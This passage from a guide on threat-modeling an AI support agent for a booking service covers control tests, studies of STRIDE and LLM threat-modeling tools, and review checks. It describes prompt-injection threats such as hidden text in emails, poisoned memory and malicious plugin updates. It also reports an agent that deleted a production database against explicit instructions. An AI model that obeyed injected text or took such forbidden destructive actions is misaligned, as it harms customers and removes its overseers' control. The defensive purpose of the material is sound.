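The booking service could reasonably send template replies automatically and ask the developer to approve the rest. The prompt should show the customer's request, the facts from the database and the full text of the reply, with any non-printing characters made visible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a vigilant user could miss data hidden in such characters. This control depends on the developer's attention, which needs testing too. The accountant could occasionally slip a false draft into the queue and count how many the developer catches.

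### From each threat to its test

For a control outside the model, the tester should call the enforcement point directly with a request that it ought to refuse. If the request succeeds even once, the control has failed. To test for the false reply, the tester should run the whole agent many times on both hostile and ordinary emails, because the outcome varies from run to run. Even if no attack succeeds in 100 independent runs, the true success rate could still be about 3% (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and a persistent attacker may find emails that the tester did not try.

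The table covers the customer-list threat, the four statements written earlier, token theft and the false reply. If the tests in its first row pass, they provide evidence for the ticket limit's rating in the attack tree.

| Threat | Requirement | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attachment makes the sub-agent request the customer list | Attenuation and outside enforcement | A token for one ticket, which the bookings service checks | Use the token to ask for every customer, first directly and then through the main agent; both requests must fail |
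| A customer moves someone else's booking | Outside enforcement | An ownership check in the same database statement as the change | Send another customer's booking number from a verified address; the date must stay the same |
| A customer with a closed ticket gets a second refund | Revocation | One refund per invoice, and a grant that ends with the ticket | Close the ticket, then use the old token and release a queued refund; no money may leave |
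| Nobody can establish who caused a change | Audit | A record that links the change to the grant and the email | Give the log to someone who did not run the test and ask whose email led to the change |
| The agent leaves out "unpaid" and cancels paid bookings | Attenuation and outside enforcement | A cancellation function that rejects paid bookings | Call the function with a paid booking; it must refuse |
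| An outsider uses a copied token | Binding | A token that works only with the sub-agent's key | Use the token from another machine without the key, which must fail; then add the key and record that it works |
| Hidden text produces a false but permitted reply | None of the eight | Templates filled from the database, and approval for all other replies | Send many hostile and ordinary emails; count false replies, false drafts that the developer approves, and ordinary requests completed |

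## Judging whether the threat model is good enough

Testing controls against listed threats does not reveal which threats are missing from the list. Finding the missing threats is the harder part of a review, and someone other than the analyst should do it. The reviewer only has to judge whether the model is good enough for a particular decision, not whether it is complete. For example, a reviewer might let the agent move bookings unattended but not let it issue refunds until someone has analysed them properly.

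### What people find with STRIDE

The closest evidence about human analysts comes from experiments on ordinary software rather than agents. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students use STRIDE in teams on a newspaper's digital publishing system. Across the ten teams in the main part of the study, an average of 81% of the threats a team reported were correct, but the teams found only 36% of the threats that applied. They identified 1.8 correct threats an hour, not counting the time spent writing them up. Four later teams analysed a version with login and access controls and found 31% of the threats that applied.

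Results varied widely around the average. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more, and the students seemed unaware of how much they had missed. A reviewer should therefore give little weight to how confident an analyst is or how long they worked.

The true miss rate could be even higher, because Scandariato and colleagues could count a threat as missed only if it was in Microsoft's catalogue.

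Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated a separate experiment with 45 students, who mostly worked in pairs. Only 40–43% of the reported threats were correct, against about 60% in the original, partly because some teams left out descriptions. Participants in both experiments produced fewer repudiation and elevation-of-privilege threats than threats of other kinds. Both matter for delegated authority, so checking whether the model covers them is a good place for a reviewer to start.

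Even experts can describe threats in too little detail. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a case study with automotive experts, neither of the two teams reported an incorrect threat, but 15 of the STRIDE team's 27 threats lacked enough detail to judge. For instance, the team agreed that a phone could be hacked but didn't discuss how.

There is less evidence about reviewing itself. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) notes that earlier experiments had not examined how to help people validate threats already on a list. The reviewer's checks suggested below are also untested.

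### What ThreatForest produces

*ThreatForest*, by employees of AWS, automates most of the analyst's work. One agent reads a code repository and records the application's services, logins and data flows. Another asks the user about anything unclear, so the user can mention grants that the code does not show. Other agents write threat statements, build attack trees, match each step to a technique in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and propose mitigations. Ordinary code checks the format at each stage, and people can correct the results at three points.

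The researchers ran it on seven sample applications, including a travel booking system, and compared it with a single call to the same model.

| Average per application | ThreatForest | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of threat statements | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Quality of attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Steps matched to a defensible technique | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Quality of mitigations | 0.68 | 0.78 |
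| Attack steps | 240 | 87 |
| Cost | $7.78 | $1.33 |

On the quality scale, 0.5 means "acceptable" and 0.75 means "good". ThreatForest's advantage is breadth, since the single call did better on everything except the trees. ThreatForest produced exactly 12 threats for each of the seven applications, so the count probably reflects the tool more than the applications.

ThreatForest matches steps to techniques poorly because it picks the technique whose description is most similar to the step's wording. In one tree, it assigned the technique "Serverless Execution" to the precondition that an insider already had database permissions. ThreatForest also uses these similarity scores to estimate how likely each step is to succeed, so a reviewer should not rely on its probabilities.

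Three language models scored every item, each with a different focus, and a fourth could confirm or lower the scores but not raise them. Human experts could then review the results, but the published scores do not depend on that review. Of the quality ratings that a judge from another model family repeated, 97.6% were within one level of the panel's.

That agreement suggests the scoring was consistent. But nobody attacked the applications or checked the trees against known flaws, so the scores measure the quality of the documents, not whether ThreatForest found real problems. ASTRIDE's evaluation did not count missed threats either. The ThreatForest experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. A newer model would probably write better documents, but a higher score would still not show whether it had found real problems.

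### Testing a threat model against known flaws

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring this. It used two deliberately vulnerable applications with 70 flaws in total. The tools received diagrams and descriptions but not the list of flaws. For each flaw, an expert then judged whether at least one threat described it or the condition behind it.

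Their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses a language model, covered 65 of the 70 flaws. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool covered 39 and missed all ten flaws in a banking application's AI support feature. Without those ten, ThreMoLIA would still have covered 55 of the remaining 60, compared with 39 for Microsoft's tool.

The comparison favours ThreMoLIA in some ways. Its best result on the banking application came from merging two runs, and the model may have seen both applications in training, although the researchers renamed them. They also didn't count false alarms, so a tool that listed every imaginable threat would get a perfect score.

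Comparisons with human work are less favourable to language models. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with those of novices and experts. The tools did poorly, especially on the threats that experts found. However, the study used a program to match threats by similar wording, which worked badly in *ThreatForest*, so some of the gap may come from the matching. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* used a reference list of 745 known threats and also found that the models' output lacked the depth and reliability of experts' work, though it included plausible threats missing from the list. Both studies used older models, so they probably understate what current ones can do.

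The developer could borrow the idea of planted flaws. The accountant could ask a colleague to add five faults to a description of the booking service, such as a token that never expires or a sub-agent that can ask a stronger agent for anything. The number of faults the analyst finds would be a small but direct measure of how well the method works.

### Which threats have experiments behind them

A reviewer also needs to know which threats on the list are supported by experiments. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) sorts the threats in 66 studies into 32 families, then examines 22 studies that carried out attacks on agents and released code, data or other materials. Releasing materials makes a study easier to repeat but doesn't show that anyone has repeated it.

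The survey does not count how many of the 32 families the 22 studies demonstrated. Its short summaries of the studies still give a rough picture for delegated authority:

| Threat | Coverage in the 22 summaries |
|---|---|
| Hostile text leads an agent to misuse a tool | Many studies |
| Poisoned memory changes later behaviour | Several studies |
| An attacker forges an agent's identity or alters messages between agents | One study |
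| An agent gains privileges it should not have | One study names this |
| An attacker steals a token or misuses a delegated credential | No study names this |
| An attacker manipulates a person's approval | No study names this |

Only seven of the studies tested a defence. Sixteen tested single agents, so a high likelihood rating for injection through a support email has much more experimental support than any rating for the hop between the main agent and the support sub-agent.

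Baek and colleagues caution that a gap in their selection doesn't mean no evidence exists. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, for example, is not among the 22 they selected. A reviewer should mark a threat that falls in such a gap as needing other evidence, not as unlikely.

The survey also distinguishes three results that studies often report as "attack success". In the booking service, hostile text might change what the model writes, lead the sub-agent to request the customer list, or get the list to an outsider. If an analyst cites a 40% success rate as evidence of a leak, the reviewer should check which of these results the study measured.

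### Replay a known incident

The reviewer can take a published incident, imagine it happening in this deployment and check whether a statement in the threat model covers it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records to choose from, each with a source and a quotation. In 92 of them nobody attacked the system, and 87 of those caused real harm, but all 1,054 cases in the InjecAgent benchmark start with an attacker's text. At least one of the incidents the reviewer picks should therefore have no attacker.

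The deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent is a good choice. The agent reportedly deleted it during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The booking service's list already has a statement about an agent that leaves "unpaid" out of a cancellation command, but there the developer had asked for a change. Nothing on the list covers a change that the developer had forbidden, so the reviewer should add a statement:

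> The main agent has been told to change nothing, but it has the product's database password and can delete the bookings table. This would erase every booking record, damaging the production database and disrupting the programs that depend on it.

The replay also shows that a limit on cancellations would not be enough, because the agent could delete the table directly.

A threat statement should count as covering an incident only if it names the authority involved and a path that exists in the deployment. "The agent misuses a tool" is too vague to help because it would cover almost any incident. For example, a reviewer who replays the Cline compromise should be led to any storage shared between a program that reads strangers' text and a more powerful program.

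The registry is less useful for judging likelihood. It contains only published events, and Kumar and colleagues warn against using it to estimate failure rates. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't report how any safeguards performed. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

### Trace one action back to a person

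The reviewer, not the analyst, should choose an action from the logs, preferably one from when the developer was asleep or away. For example, the reviewer might choose the queued refund that the payment process sent at 11:00 on 2 December. The reviewer then traces the payment back through the queue, the sub-agent's request and its token to the developer's grant of 2 November, asking for a record at every step.

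The trail stops at the queue because the payment process did not check or record the grant. Even a complete trail would not show whether the developer still wanted the agent to issue these refunds, so the reviewer should also ask the developer. The answer would be no, because the job had ended on 6 November.

### Remove a control

The reviewer can also remove a control on paper and recalculate the attack tree. Suppose the booking service has both the ticket limit and a reply check, a filter outside the model that blocks replies containing another customer's data. The impact is High, and so is the likelihood of manipulating the model.

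| Controls in place | Obtain the records | Send them out | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Low | Low | 3 |
| Ticket limit only | Low | High | 3 |
| Reply check only | High | Low | 3 |
| Neither | High | High | 9 |

If an attacker has to both obtain the records and send them out, and a separate control blocks each step, removing either control alone doesn't change the score. Both controls are still useful, because each protects against the failure of the other. The reviewer should therefore also remove controls in pairs, and check the ratings inside the attack tree as well as the final score. If removing a control changes none of these ratings, the analyst has listed it without connecting it to the threat.

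The reviewer can run the same check on a test copy of the service by turning off the ticket limit and repeating the test in which the sub-agent's token requests every customer record. If the request still fails, something else is blocking it, and the original test was not evidence that the ticket limit works.

### Write a second list

Because analysts miss so much, the reviewer should write their own list of threats before reading the analyst's. The overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many threats both have missed. If the analyst finds 12 threats, the reviewer finds 10 and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 are still missing.

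The formula assumes that the two people work independently and that every threat is equally easy to find. If both start from OWASP's catalogue, they will probably miss the threats it omits, and the estimate will be too low.

### Signs of a weak model

Some weaknesses are visible before the reviewer runs any checks.

| Sign | What to ask the analyst |
|---|---|
| One box called "agent" with one credential | Which programs can use the credential, directly or by asking another program? |
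| No threat without an attacker | What happens if the agent misreads a proper instruction? |
| Grants with no expiry | What event ends each grant, and what happens if nobody notices it? |
| No repudiation threats | Who could deny this action, and what record would settle the dispute? |
| Controls that exist only in a prompt | What refuses the action if the model ignores the prompt? |
| Low ratings with no evidence beside them | Who tested the control, and when? |
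| Statements that would fit any company | Which tool, record and person does this threat involve? |

None of these proves the model is bad. A small agent with one read-only credential may need only one box. But the analyst should be able to answer the question quickly.

### When to review again

Baek and colleagues note that the same model with the same prompt can behave differently when its memory, tools or contact with other agents change. They recommend that researchers record the model version and settings, prompts, tool versions, permissions, starting memory and how the agents are arranged. The developer can save the same information at each review and later compare it with the running system.

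Most changes require only part of the work again:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or a new credential that an agent can reach | Both graphs and the check of each tool call |
| A new agent or a new route between agents | The delegation chain and the search for harmful combinations |
| A new source of text, such as a web chat | The influence graph and the search for confused deputies |
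| A new model or prompt | Tests that run the whole agent |
| A new program that relies on the database | The impact ratings |
| A change of staff, such as the accountant leaving | Grants, approvals and the names of responsible people |
| An incident or near miss | The replay, and every statement that should have covered it |

Direct tests of the bookings service do not depend on the model, so a new model alone is no reason to repeat them.

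A plugin can also change without the developer doing anything. Security researchers use the term "rug pull" for a tool that behaves well until people trust it and then turns malicious. The developer should therefore lock each plugin to a known version and treat an update as a new tool. The agent's memory changes too often for every change to trigger a review, so the whole-agent tests should sometimes use a copy of the memory it has built up in real work.

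The review also needs a fixed date, because some problems arise without any change to the software, settings or permissions. For example, the refund permission remained in place after the job it was for had ended.
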